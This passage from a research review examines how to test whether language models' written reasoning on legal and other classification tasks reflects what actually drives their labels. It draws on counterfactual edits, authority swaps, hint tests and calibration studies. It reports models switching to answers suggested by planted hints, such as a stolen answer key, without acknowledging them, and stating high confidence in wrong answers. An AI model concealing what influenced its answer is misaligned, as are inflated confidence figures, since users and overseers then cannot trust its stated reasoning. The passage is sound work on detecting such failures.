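In Andy's case, reliable interactions made up 41.5% of the total interaction strength for SaulLM and 44.5% for BAI-Law-13B, a Chinese legal model. "With a shovel" raised SaulLM's score for Andy's assault by 0.93, far more than "bit" did (0.33), although Bob held the shovel. Chen and colleagues tested four models on five collections of English and Chinese cases, with 100 cases for each task, and report that over half of the interactions were unreasonable or incorrect grounds for the judgment.

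The researchers prove that their interactions reproduce the model's score exactly for all 1,024 versions. But they calculate the interactions from those same scores, and the formula would fit any set of scores equally well. The better evidence is that a few interactions reproduce most of the model's behaviour, though this does not show that the model uses these interactions to compute its judgment.

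The definition of "reliable" is also strict. Separating Andy's acts from Bob's requires paying attention to Bob, yet any AND interaction that includes one of Bob's acts counts as unreliable. The measure also adds up absolute strengths, so two misleading interactions that cancel each other out still count in full. The researchers estimated that more than 60% of the interaction effects cancelled out.

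A model with a serious fault can also score high. In a robbery case, more than 80% of the interaction strength was reliable whether the victim was a judge or a volunteer, yet SaulLM answered "robbery" for the judge and "not mentioned" for the volunteer. The method can also miss shortcuts in the rest of the text, because it tests only the ten phrases the experts picked.

Chen and colleagues argue that the models' preference for simple interactions challenges the idea that language models can carry out long chains of reasoning. But they tested small models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and scored the label directly after the case, without letting the model write a trace first. The study therefore compares the influences on an immediate judgment with lawyers' knowledge, and doesn't show whether those influences would have appeared in a written trace.

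A researcher could extend the method by comparing the phrases that influence the label with those cited in the trace. If "with a shovel" pushed the label towards assault but the trace mentioned only the bite and the axe, the trace would have left out a phrase that affected the label. This test would take considerable computation, because a model that reasons before it answers would have to write a new trace for each of the 1,024 versions.

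## Testing whether the label responds to the facts and law the trace cites

Editing a trace shows whether the label depends on the written steps. A researcher can also make a *counterfactual edit*, which changes one fact or rule in the input, and then have the model write a new trace and label. If the first trace gives the San Francisco location as a reason, moving the arbitration elsewhere should affect the label. Chuang, Wang and colleagues explain in *FaithLM* that contradicting the content of a faithful explanation should shift the prediction. This test works well when a label has one reason behind it, but legal labels often have several.

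### Editing the arbitration clause

The expert objected to binding arbitration, a foreign location and the arbitrator's discretion. An edit that removes all three might read:

> The consumer may go to court, or may choose arbitration in the consumer's own country under the law of that country.

The correct label is now "fair". The clause still contains the word "arbitration", so a model that reacts only to that word will answer "unfair" again. If the model's label changes, at least one of the three terms probably influenced it, but we can't tell which.

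It is tempting to find out by changing one term at a time. Suppose that each of the three reasons is enough to make the clause unfair. Let $b$, $a$ and $d$ equal 1 if the arbitration is binding, abroad and discretionary, and 0 if not. The clause is unfair when $U = 1$, where

$$U = 1 - (1 - b)(1 - a)(1 - d).$$

Moving the arbitration to the consumer's country changes $a$ to 0, but $U$ is still 1 because two reasons remain. A model would answer "unfair" both times whether it had weighed the location carefully or never noticed it, so the unchanged label doesn't show which it did.

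| Version of the clause | Correct label | What the answer "unfair" shows |
|---|---|---|
| Binding, San Francisco, discretion | Unfair | The starting point |
| Binding, consumer's country, discretion | Unfair | Nothing about the location |
| Binding, consumer's country, law | Unfair | Nothing about the location or the discretion |
| Optional, consumer's country, law | Fair | Removing all three reasons did not change the label |

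To test the location alone, the researcher needs two versions of the clause in which nothing else could make it unfair. Both would provide for optional arbitration under ordinary law, one in San Francisco and the other where the consumer lives. The San Francisco version may not be unfair, though, because a consumer who can go to court instead loses little from an inconvenient option, and fully optional arbitration is clearly fair under the guidelines of Lippi and colleagues. If the lawyers agree with the guidelines, the location matters only when arbitration is compulsory, and the formula above is wrong. Three terms give only eight versions of the clause, so two lawyers can label all of them before anyone runs the model.

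A finer measurement than the label also helps. In a study of Chinese criminal charges, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *PROSE*, recorded the gap between a model's internal scores for its two possible answers. For the arbitration clause $x$, this margin would be

$$s(x) = z_{\text{unfair}}(x) - z_{\text{fair}}(x).$$

If moving the arbitration home lowers the margin from 4 to 2.5, the location probably influenced the model, even though the label is still "unfair". Wang and colleagues measured the margin just before the model answered. After a long trace, the margin at that point will often be extreme, because the trace has already argued for one label. In that case, the researcher can run each version many times and compare how often the model answers "unfair".

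*Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) used a similar measurement outside law. Llama-3.1-70B read several documents about a yes-or-no question and named the one whose removal would change its decision most. The researchers then removed each document $d_j$ from the set $D$ in turn, and found the one with the largest effect on the probability of "yes":

$$k = \arg\max_j \left| P(\text{Yes} \mid q, D \setminus d_j) - P(\text{Yes} \mid q, D) \right|$$

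The model had named the document whose removal had the largest effect for only 26% of 200 questions. This test has the same weakness as changing one term in the clause. If two documents make the same point, removing either may have almost no effect, and the "most important" document may rank first by only a small margin. The model also had to predict the effect of a removal, which is harder than listing its reasons.

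### Rules for a valid edit

A lawyer has to confirm the new correct label without seeing the model's answer, because small edits can easily fail to have the intended legal effect. Changing "shall" to "may" in the San Francisco clause gives "Any dispute may be settled by binding arbitration", which looks optional but doesn't specify who chooses. If the platform can insist on arbitration, the consumer is no better off. Two lawyers should label each edited clause independently, and the researcher should drop or rewrite any clause on which they disagree.

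In *PROSE*, Wang and colleagues built 11,478 pairs of cases covering 261 criminal charges. The facts establish the charge in one version of each pair but not in the other, because one decisive condition is different. That condition may concern an element of the offence, whether the act was unlawful, or whether the defendant was culpable. The researchers removed phrases that revealed the outcome, planned which condition to change, generated the new version and ran automated checks of the facts and the law. Criminal-law annotators then inspected a stratified sample. In a test with only a few hundred clauses, lawyers can check every clause instead of a sample.

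Each edit should change only one thing, apart from details that would otherwise contradict it. If an edit moves the arbitration to the consumer's country, it also has to remove a later sentence about hearings in California. Replacing a fact is usually better than deleting it, because a deletion also shortens the text. Wang and colleagues guarded against this with a second set of cases, in which one version omits only inessential details and keeps enough evidence for the charge. A model therefore can't succeed by treating every short description as a weak case.

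*ICE* (2026) tested explanations from seven language models on four English tasks and found that measured faithfulness differed by up to 44 percentage points depending on the type of edit. It also compared each explanation with random selections from the same text. A researcher could do the same with a contract by checking whether changing the words a trace cites affects the label more than changing an equal number of other words.

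Some edits should not change the label. *Which Changes Matter?* (2026) divides legal edits into "should-change" and "should-not-change" ones, and by its standard a good model responds only to the first kind. *LLMs on Trial* (2025) replaced legally irrelevant facts in real judicial documents, with each alternative in a separate query so that the model could not compare them. In the arbitration clause, a researcher could replace San Francisco with Los Angeles. A European consumer would still have to go abroad, so the label should stay "unfair".

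Without these controls, a model could look responsive by being unstable or by favouring one label. For example, a model that calls everything "fair" gets every repaired clause right. Wang and colleagues therefore measured both wrong guilty verdicts and wrong not-guilty verdicts. They also adjusted the hidden states of Qwen3-8B in a direction learned from pairs the model had judged correctly. A large enough adjustment could correct 70.6% to 83.2% of the wrong guilty verdicts when they used a separate direction for each legal stage. But the same adjustments weakened the model's support for correct guilty verdicts in the matching cases. The safest score counts a pair as correct only if the model labels both versions correctly.

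The last control is to paraphrase the clause instead of the trace. A lawyer confirms that the legal meaning is the same, and the researcher counts how often the label still changes. If fact edits change 45% of labels and paraphrases change 15%, ordinary instability could account for about a third of the changes seen after fact edits.

### Comparing the edits with the trace

The edits identify facts that influenced the label, and the researcher can then check whether the trace cites them. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) defines two errors a model can make when it lists the outside information it relied on. In an *omission*, the model leaves out information that influenced its answer, and in a *false attribution*, it cites information that did not. These definitions also apply to the facts of a clause.

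Suppose a researcher tests 100 facts across many clauses. Changing the fact affects the label in 40 cases, and the traces cite 30 of those facts, so the omission rate is 25%. The other 60 facts have no effect, but the traces cite 24 of them, a false-attribution rate of 40%. Balanced accuracy combines the two:

$$1 - \frac{0.25 + 0.40}{2} = 0.675$$

The false-attribution rate can count a redundant reason as a false one. If the trace cites the San Francisco location, and changing only the location leaves the label at "unfair", this method counts the citation as false, even though the model may have relied on all three reasons. The researcher should therefore calculate the rate only from pairs in which the fact determines the label.

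### Swapping the legal authority

*Cited but Not Consulted* is the most direct test of whether the law cited in a trace affects the verdict. The researchers tested seven openly downloadable models with 8 to 70 billion parameters on four legal datasets, usually with 30 cases per condition. The prompt told each model to reason step by step, name the legal test, statute, precedent or clause it relied on, and then give a verdict.

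One test used cases from the European Court of Human Rights, keeping the facts the same and changing the article in the question. In one example, prison staff read a detainee's private medical correspondence. The model considers first whether this violated Article 8, on private life, and then whether it violated Article 3, on torture and inhuman treatment. A model that takes the article into account should find a violation of Article 8 but probably not of Article 3.

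The other datasets needed different swaps. In US Supreme Court opinions, the researchers changed the subject area, for example from criminal procedure to economic activity. In ContractNLI's non-disclosure agreements, they replaced an obligation to give notice of a compelled disclosure with a ban on solicitation. In CaseHOLD, they replaced the name of the cited case with "Doe v. Roe" and left the rest of the passage and the five possible holdings unchanged.

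| Dataset | What changed | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Human rights and Supreme Court cases | The article or the subject area | 30.0%–76.7% |
| ContractNLI | The contractual obligation | 43.3%–50.0% |
| CaseHOLD | The name of the cited case | 0.0%–21.7% |

The models named the correct authority in 66.7% to 100% of their outputs. However, the prompt required them to name an authority, and they usually repeated the one in the question in their opening sentence. The researchers seem right to conclude that naming an authority is a poor guide to whether the verdict depends on it. It is hard to judge from these percentages how strongly the verdicts depended on the law.

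The two contractual obligations had different correct answers in only 12 of the 30 ContractNLI agreements, so a perfect model would have changed its verdict 40% of the time. Every model changed its verdict slightly more often than that, so the models look about right on the headline figures.

The 12 agreements with different correct answers are more revealing. The models changed their verdicts on only 50.0% to 66.7% of them. Qwen3-8B changed 13 verdicts in the full sample, eight on these 12 agreements and five on the other 18, where the correct answer was the same both times.

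The researchers drew similar samples of human rights and Supreme Court cases in which the correct verdicts differed. The table gives the results for Articles 8 and 3, along with two controls. One control reworded the question without changing its meaning, and the researchers ran it only for this pair of articles. The other replaced the article with a made-up authority.

| Verdicts that changed (%) | Article swapped, all cases | Article swapped, correct verdicts differ | Question reworded | Made-up authority |
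|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 33.3 | 48.1 | 13.8 | 43.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 31.0 | 51.9 | 13.8 | 51.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.6 | 53.3 | 23.3 | 46.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 40.7 | 21.4 | 14.8 | 17.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 36.7 | 43.3 | 16.7 | 10.0 |

For every model, rewording changed fewer verdicts than swapping the article, so the swap had some effect of its own. But rewording still changed verdicts at 36% to 46% of the rate that swapping did, so instability could explain a good part of the changes that followed a swap.

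The results for the made-up authority are harder to interpret. It changed more verdicts than the real swap did for both Qwen models, and the researchers call this evidence mixed. They intended it to measure general instability, but changing "violation" to "no violation" may be correct, because no one can violate an article that doesn't exist. About half of the sampled cases involved a violation of the original article, so a careful model might change about half of its verdicts.

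The strongest evidence is in the second column, where a perfect model would score 100%. Perfection is too much to expect, though, because a model can consider Article 3 seriously and still get the law wrong. If a model answers each question correctly with probability $p$, and its mistakes are independent, its two verdicts will differ with probability

$$p^2 + (1 - p)^2,$$

since they differ when both are right and also when both are wrong. Qwen3-8B answered 88.9% of the Article 8 questions correctly. With the same accuracy on Article 3, it would have changed its verdict in about 80% of these cases, but it did so in 48.1%. This calculation is rough, but it suggests that legal mistakes alone don't explain the shortfall. Llama-3-8B was right about Article 8 only 48.1% of the time, so its low score may mostly reflect weak legal ability.

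Model size alone didn't determine how often a model changed its verdicts. Llama-3.3-70B, the largest model, changed 40.0% of its verdicts on human rights cases and 76.7% on Supreme Court cases. A 14-billion-parameter model trained for legal reasoning was no more responsive than the general models as a group, although the researchers had to reconstruct it from partial releases.

### When the verdict settled

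The researchers also used the logit lens to decode the verdict after each sentence and find the commitment step. No model committed to a verdict before it first named the authority. As the researchers acknowledge, this result could hardly have been different, because the models usually named the authority in their first sentence and the measurements began at the end of that sentence. It is therefore only weak evidence that the citation wasn't an afterthought.

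They then checked whether the trace named the authority again at or after the commitment step. For Articles 8 and 3, between 20.0% and 70.0% of traces did, depending on the model. Naming the article again did not go together with a responsive verdict. Llama-3.1-8B changed its verdict most often but had the third-lowest rate of naming the article again, while Qwen3-14B changed its verdict least often and had the highest rate. This measure is only a rough sign that a model used the article, since a model can use it without mentioning it, or repeat its name by rote.

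The commitment steps are uncertain in the human rights cases. "Violation" takes several tokens, so the researchers couldn't read its probability directly. They sorted the 200 most likely next tokens into words suggesting a violation and words suggesting no violation, then corrected for how common each group was. For Qwen3-8B, this correction moved the commitment step in eight of 30 cases.

### What the authority swap can establish

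The main difficulty with the swap is that changing the article also changes the legal question, a problem the researchers say they could not fully remove. Whether a state violated Article 8 is a separate question from whether it violated Article 3. A model that gives the same verdict on both may be relying on a general impression of how badly the state behaved, or it may have analysed each article properly. The Supreme Court test is even further removed from legal authority, because criminal procedure is a topic rather than a rule.

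The CaseHOLD swap avoids this problem because the question stays the same, but the models may not need the cited case's name, since the passage often contains enough information to identify the holding without it. *Commit or Abstain?* made a similar edit to test for memorised cases, and there a stable answer suggested that the model was not relying on memory. The low rate of changed answers in CaseHOLD is therefore only weak evidence that the models ignored the law.

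The uncertainty is also large with only 30 cases. The 95% interval for Qwen3-14B's 31.0% runs from 13.8% to 48.3%, and most differences between models could be due to chance. A rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points with 30 cases and about 7 with 200. A study that compares models or prompts therefore needs a few hundred cases.

For the arbitration clause, a better test would change the rule but keep the question the same. One prompt could include a short invented statute under which arbitration abroad is unfair, and another could include a version under which it is fair. The clause should offer optional arbitration under ordinary law, so that none of its other features decides the label. The instructions should state that only the invented statute applies, because a model may otherwise apply the European law it learned in training. If the trace quotes the second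 statute correctly but the label is still "unfair", the model has cited the rule without following it.

### Editing one fact in a criminal case

*JPO* includes the largest of these tests that lawyers edited by hand. It trains models to predict Chinese criminal judgments in four steps: facts, statute, charge and sentence. Legal collaborators changed one decisive fact in each of 500 test cases, such as the severity of an injury, the quantity of drugs or the amount of money. In one of the study's cases, a man pushes his neighbour during an argument and breaks the neighbour's leg. Chinese law punishes an intentional minor injury with up to three years in prison and a serious one with three to ten. If an editor changes the injury from minor to serious, the predicted sentence should rise.

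The researchers counted how often the cited statute, the charge or the sentence changed in the direction the law requires:

| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | Expected change |
|---|---|
| Before legal training | 43% |
| After learning from written explanations | 61% |
| After further training with rewards | 83% |

Even the best version failed to respond properly in about 85 of the 500 cases. The improvement is large, but the study reports no paraphrase control for this test. A predicted sentence can move by a few months for no legal reason, and about half of these random changes would be in the right direction. If a change in the predicted sentence alone counted as a success, some of the successes may be noise, especially for the untrained model.

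The fact edits show that the trained model's output responds better to facts that matter in law. The researchers also take the result as evidence that the traces "drive the prediction rather than decorate it", but it doesn't show this, because the model could have taken the new fact directly from the edited case without using its written steps. Only a test that edits the trace can show whether the model uses those steps.

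*JPO* also compared two ways of having the teacher model write training explanations. In the main version, the prompt made the teacher reason from the facts through the four steps. In the other, the prompt let it start from the judgment and work backward. After the same further training, the model that had learned from the forward explanations made the expected change in 83% of the edited cases, compared with 60% for the model that had learned from the backward ones.

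The two models' scores for predicting sentences in ordinary cases were much closer, at 0.522 and 0.551, so those scores alone would not have revealed the large difference. The forward explanations aren't necessarily faithful either, because their writer also knew the answer, and the researchers concede that they may be post-hoc.

Both *JPO* and *Cited but Not Consulted* used step-by-step reasoning, so neither shows how a model would respond to such edits under a metacognitive prompt.

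### Adding a hint and looking for an admission

Unlike counterfactual edits, which change something the trace should cite, a hint test adds something that should carry no weight and checks whether the trace mentions its influence. Young writes in *Lie to Me* that the method goes back to Turpin and colleagues (2023), who added biasing features to prompts, such as attributing an answer to an authority figure or arranging worked examples so that the position of the correct option followed a pattern. These features changed the models' answers, but the models' explanations did not mention them.

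Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested reasoning models with six kinds of hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answer only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Young extended the test to 12 models, using 498 multiple-choice questions on school, professional and graduate-level science subjects. None of these experiments involved classifying legal texts, so the results only suggest what might happen there.

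Young first ran each question without a hint, then added one that pointed to a randomly chosen wrong answer. Some hints attributed the answer to a Stanford professor or to the model itself in an earlier conversation. Others presented it as part of the question's metadata, as the answer the automatic grader expected, or as coming from a stolen answer key. A sixth kind added no text and moved the wrong answer to the first position.

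A hint counted as influential only if the model switched to the wrong answer it suggested. The faithfulness rate is then

$$\frac{\text{influenced answers whose trace admits the hint}}{\text{all influenced answers}}.$$

Excluding the hint without text, hints influenced 10,276 answers. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, the overall acknowledgement rate for hints was 69.7%. The rate was 79.4% for the stolen answer key but only 35.5% for the supposed earlier answer. A model's rate had almost no relationship with the number of parameters it used for each token.

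The definition of influence is sensible but imperfect. A model unsure of its first answer might switch to the suggested one for a reason other than the hint, and there would then be no influence to disclose in the trace. Running each question several times without a hint would show how often this happens.

A legal hint test could add this sentence to the prompt for the San Francisco clause: "The answer key for this exercise lists the clause as fair." If the label changes to "fair" and the trace cites San Francisco as a neutral place with experienced arbitrators instead of mentioning the answer key, the trace has left out what changed the label. The hint should be something every lawyer would disregard, such as an answer key or a party's nationality. A professor's opinion would be a poor hint because lawyers often cite scholars and may be right to give their views some weight.

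### How the detection method changes the rate

Someone has to decide whether a trace admits the hint, and that decision has a large effect on the result. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three methods to the same 10,276 traces. The first searched for 38 text patterns, such as references to what a professor had suggested. It gave an overall rate of 74.4%. The second used the same patterns and sent any trace without a match to a panel of three language models, which raised the rate to 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4, asked whether the hint was a reason for the answer, gave 69.7%. (The published rates for each kind of hint imply about 82% for the patterns alone, so at least one of the pattern figures must be wrong.)

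| Traces judged to admit the hint (%) | Patterns plus panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Professor's opinion | 97.3 | 53.9 |
| Supposed earlier answer | 68.6 | 35.5 |
| Question metadata | 60.4 | 69.9 |
| Automatic grader | 80.6 | 77.7 |
| Stolen answer key | 88.4 | 79.4 |

The gap between the two methods is widest when the hint is a professor's opinion. A trace might begin "The professor favours B, but let me work this out" and then construct an argument for B that looks independent. The pattern search counts this as an admission because it contains the word "professor". Claude Sonnet 4 may classify the same trace as mentioning the hint without presenting it as a reason. The two methods disagreed on 885 of the 2,034 traces with this hint, and in 883 of those only the pattern search found an admission.

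The detection method also changed the ranking of models. Qwen3.5-27B came first of 12 with the patterns and panel, at 98.9%, but seventh with Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, at 68.3%. For DeepSeek-R1, the two methods gave 94.8% and 74.8%, while Chen and colleagues had reported 39%. Young's hints were more explicit and the model may have been a newer version, so the detection method accounts for only part of the difference between the two studies.

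Young doesn't claim that any of the three methods is correct, and no one checked them against a sample of traces labelled by hand. A legal study should include this check. Two people could record separately whether each trace mentions the hint and whether it presents the hint as a reason for the label. The researcher can then choose the automatic method that best matches their judgments, and report both rates.

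The result also depends on which text the judge reads. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched for hint-related words separately in the models' long reasoning and in their visible answers, using 10,506 cases in which the model had followed the hint:

| Where hint-related words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and visible answer | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
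| Visible answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

In the extreme case, GPT-OSS-120B, the reasoning contained such words 93.0% of the time. None of the model's 819 visible answers did, so a lawyer who saw only those answers would have had no sign of the hint.

Length partly explains this gap. The reasoning usually runs to thousands of tokens, and the search terms included ordinary words such as "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", which can easily appear by chance in a long text. A short answer may also omit the hint just because it omits most of the reasoning. Still, the gap is large enough that a hint test should cover the complete trace as well as the visible answer.

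Models may also mention helpful hints less often than harmful ones. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers with 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If this also holds in legal classification, a model with the annotation guidelines in its prompt might take its reasons from them without mentioning them.

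## Checking the model's self-criticism and stated confidence

A metacognitive trace contains the model's label before and after it criticises its judgement, so a researcher can count how often the label changed and check whether the changes were improvements. A plain chain-of-thought normally states only the final label, so it doesn't show whether the model changed its answer.

### Labels before and after the criticism

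Comparing both labels with the lawyers' label puts each clause into one of four groups. Suppose that a model labels 100 clauses and gets 70 right at the provisional stage. After criticising its judgements, it corrects 8 labels and spoils 5:

| | Final label right | Final label wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Provisional label right** | 65 | 5 |
| **Provisional label wrong** | 8 | 22 |

Accuracy rises from 70% to 73%, a gain of three points that conceals 13 changes. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, uses the same four counts to calculate two rates. The *harm rate* is the share of right answers that the model spoils, and the *recovery rate* is the share of wrong answers that it corrects:

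$$\text{harm} = \frac{5}{65 + 5} \approx 7.1\%, \qquad \text{recovery} = \frac{8}{8 + 22} \approx 26.7\%$$

If $A$ is the accuracy of the provisional labels, the change in accuracy is

$$\Delta = (1 - A) \times \text{recovery} - A \times \text{harm}.$$

With the same two rates, a model that started at 90% accuracy would lose nearly four points, because it would have far more right labels to spoil than wrong ones to correct. The break-even starting accuracy is about 79%. Llama-3.1-70B lost accuracy this way in Zhang's experiment, which asked models to double-check their answers to 3,270 yes-or-no questions about short passages. It corrected 35.0% of its wrong answers and spoiled only 5.4% of its right ones, but it had so many more right answers that it spoiled 159 and corrected 122.

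In the invented example, the gain could easily be due to chance. If each of the 13 changes had been equally likely to help or harm, a split at least as uneven as 8 to 5 would occur 58% of the time. But a model that switched 13 labels at random would correct about four and make nine correct ones wrong, and would correct eight or more only about 1% of the time. So the model seems to find its wrong labels, but 100 clauses are too few to show that criticism raises its accuracy.

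The researcher should also make a separate table for each correct label. If only ten of the 100 clauses are unfair, the eight corrections could all be fair clauses that the model had first labelled unfair, while the five labels it changed from right to wrong could be half of the unfair clauses, which a consumer organisation would not consider an improvement. The model's reasons may change even when its label doesn't, so their agreement with the lawyers' reasons is worth scoring before and after the self-criticism.

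The prompt already contains the instruction to criticise when the model gives its provisional label, so this label may differ from the one it would give without that instruction. In Zhang's experiment, the model received the instruction to revise only after it had answered. Comparing the provisional labels with those from a label-only run on the same clauses shows whether the instruction changes them.

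Zhang tested 29 openly downloadable models, none of them on legal texts. Revision lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on the questions about passages, 10 of 28 on arithmetic problems and 9 of 26 on causal reasoning. Across 11 models, average accuracy fell with all five wordings of the revision instruction, but it fell least with a neutral instruction to keep the answer unless the passage clearly contradicted it. Stronger encouragement to switch added more errors than corrections.

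Reasoning models seldom change an answer once they have written one. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) located every candidate answer in the traces of eight reasoning models on mathematics problems. Over 90% of the passages between successive candidate answers left the answer unchanged, and usually under 2% corrected it. The text after the first candidate answer made up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. If legal traces are similar, the criticism stage will usually end with "the first judgement stands", and that phrase alone is weak evidence that the model reconsidered anything.

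More elaborate prompts may help models correct themselves. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) reports that prompting for fuller reflection corrected 69.3% of cases in which self-correction had previously failed. All of those cases had wrong answers, so the figure doesn't show how many right answers the same prompt would make wrong.

*Think²* has a similar gap. Its prompt has three phases (planning, monitoring and evaluation), taken from the psychologist Ann Brown's account of how people regulate their thinking. With this prompt, the model improved its answer after 12 of 24 errors, compared with 7 of 43 with simpler prompts. This comparison left out the five-stage prompt, which the researchers tested only for accuracy. Llama-3-8B was no more accurate with the five-stage prompt than with chain-of-thought on any of six tasks, while the reasoning model Qwen3-8B was more accurate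 on four.

*Think²* also objects to testing metacognition on simple classification tasks, including the legal ones Wang and Zhao used, because such tasks need little deliberation. This objection is too broad for law, since trained lawyers can disagree about a single clause. But if a sample contains only easy clauses, the model will have hardly any errors to correct.

### Testing whether the criticism has any effect

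Comparing the labels before and after the criticism doesn't show whether the criticism had an effect, because the label might have changed anyway or might have stayed the same only because of the criticism. A researcher can test for an effect by replacing one stage and letting the model continue from there. No published study appears to have done this with metacognitive traces of legal texts, so the two tests below are proposed adaptations of work on other subjects.

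The first test replaces the provisional label with its opposite. In the trace for the San Francisco clause, the researcher changes "PROVISIONAL LABEL: unfair" to "fair", deletes everything after it and has the model write a new criticism. The old criticism must be deleted because it concludes that the first judgement stands, which would now support the wrong label. If the model returns to "unfair", it can reject a bad first answer. If it keeps "fair", its criticism may only justify whichever label comes before it.

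The closest existing experiment is by Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*. Models chose between two possible latitudes for a city and later made a final choice, with their first answer either visible or hidden. Seeing its first answer made Gemma 3 12B more likely to repeat it. The model changed its answer in 13.1% of runs when the first answer was visible and 32.5% when it was hidden.

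The researchers then used an easier task, deciding which of two numbers was even, and replaced the visible answer with the wrong one. The model abandoned this planted answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% for its own answer, so it was evidently not just copying. But it kept the planted answer in about a quarter of runs, even though it could otherwise do the task perfectly. Some of those runs included advice from a fictitious second model, which may have made the wrong answer more persuasive.

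Changing only the label may be too weak a test. *Recompute or Reuse?* (Fan, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models that read both images and text. Each model reasoned about one image, then reconsidered the question with a different image and the old reasoning still in view. Removing the old answer made little difference, but removing the old evidence raised the share of answers that fitted the new image by 43.8 percentage points, compared with removing the same amount of other text.

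A second version of the legal test should therefore also replace the interpretation of the clause and the reasons for the provisional label. The effect may be smaller than in the image experiment, where the old evidence was wrong for the new image. In the legal test, the clause stays the same, so the model can check any planted reason against it.

The other proposed test keeps the provisional label but replaces the criticism with one from another case. For the San Francisco arbitration clause, the replacement could be a criticism of a termination clause: "The provider must give thirty days' notice, so the first judgement was too harsh." If the final label is "unfair" with the original criticism, with this irrelevant one and with none, the criticism had no visible effect. If the irrelevant criticism changes the label to "fair", the model followed the criticism's conclusion without checking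 whether its reason applied, so a final label that follows the criticism is not always a good sign.

A lawyer can test whether the model weighs the content of an objection by writing sound objections to wrong provisional labels and unsound objections of similar length to correct ones. The model should change its label after the sound objections and keep it after the unsound ones. As with other trace edits, each version needs an unedited rerun from the same point for comparison.

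The criticism should have the same length limit throughout, because *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that reply length affects whether a challenge leads a model to correct an error or abandon a right answer. Another condition could replace the request for criticism with a plain instruction to check the answer. *DoubtBench* (2026) similarly separates self-doubt from the instruction to check that often comes with it.

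### Comparing the criticism with a lawyer's doubts

Expert explanations usually defend a label and leave out the doubts the expert had while choosing it. No legal dataset appears to record these doubts, so the researcher would have to ask lawyers for them. After choosing a label, and before seeing any model's output, each lawyer could write the best argument for the other label and list any missing information that might change the answer.

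For the San Francisco clause, a lawyer might raise two doubts. The words "at the arbitrator's discretion" could refer only to procedure, in which case the law would still govern the outcome. Another part of the contract might exempt European consumers from the clause. The scorer can split these doubts into units and match them with the model's, as with reasons.

The invented five-stage trace for this clause would match one of the two doubts, because it mentions a possible exception for European consumers. That mention appears only in the confidence statement, so the scorer has to read that stage too. The trace's criticism begins "Arbitration can be fair", which is too general to match either doubt because a model could write it about any arbitration clause. A shuffled baseline would show how often the model writes such general criticism.

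It also matters which clauses the model expresses doubt about. If two lawyers disagree about 20 of 100 clauses, a model that identifies legal uncertainty well should express more doubt about those 20 than about the rest.

### Wang and Zhao's confidence figures

Wang and Zhao counted any stated confidence above 75% as high and compared it with whether the answer was right:

| Share of all answers | Right | Wrong |
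|---|---|---|
| **High confidence** | 55.6% | 32.5% |
| **Low confidence** | 5.1% | 6.8% |

They conclude that the method's assessments of its own performance are typically accurate, citing its many confident, correct answers. They also describe the model as "predominantly correct about its inaccuracy" when its confidence is low. They acknowledge that it makes a considerable number of confident mistakes and that its calibration needs work.

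The same figures support a much less favourable reading. The models were highly confident in 88.1% of their answers, and

$$\frac{55.6}{55.6 + 32.5} \approx 63\%$$

of those were right. Every one of those answers came with a stated confidence above 75%, so the models were overconfident by at least 12 percentage points. When confidence was low, 43% of answers were right and 57% were wrong, which hardly counts as "predominantly" wrong. About 83% of all errors came with high confidence. A lawyer who reviewed only the low-confidence labels would have missed five errors in six.

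The large number of confident, right answers is also weak evidence of self-knowledge. Overall, 60.7% of answers were right. If confidence had been completely unrelated to accuracy, we would still expect

$$0.881 \times 0.607 \approx 53.5\%$$

of answers to be both confident and right. The actual figure is only about two points higher. There was some useful information in the stated confidence, since confident answers were right more often than unsure ones, but not much.

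The model's stated confidence was also high in Wang and Zhao's two published examples of self-criticism making a correct answer wrong. It stated 90% confidence in the wrong answer in one and 85% in the other.

These figures pool ten datasets and four models from 2023 or earlier, with no separate results for law. The overall accuracy of 60.7% is well below the average of about 75 implied by the published scores, perhaps because answers with several labels were counted more strictly. The figures are a reason to test stated confidence, but they don't show how well a current model would do on consumer contracts.

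### Confidence in newer models

Calibration and sensitivity are easy to confuse. A model is well *calibrated* if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that, for example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Its confidence is *sensitive* if it is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. A model that states 70% confidence for every clause and gets 70% of them right is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a reader choose which clauses to review.

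The *Brier score* reflects both properties. If $p_i$ is the stated confidence in answer $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, the score for $N$ answers is

$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} (p_i - o_i)^2,$$

and lower is better. A model that always states 92% and is right 63% of the time scores 0.32. It would do better to state 50% every time, which gives 0.25.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, calculated Brier scores for 15 leading models. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several scored worse than a baseline that guesses at random but states its confidence correctly. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a somewhat better picture. Confidence rose strongly with accuracy, but models were overconfident on some tasks, including reasoning questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American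 law schools. In a separate test with four levels of difficulty, overconfidence grew as the questions got harder. That is a bad combination for legal review, where the hard cases most need a warning. Small models may give almost no warning at all: according to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong.

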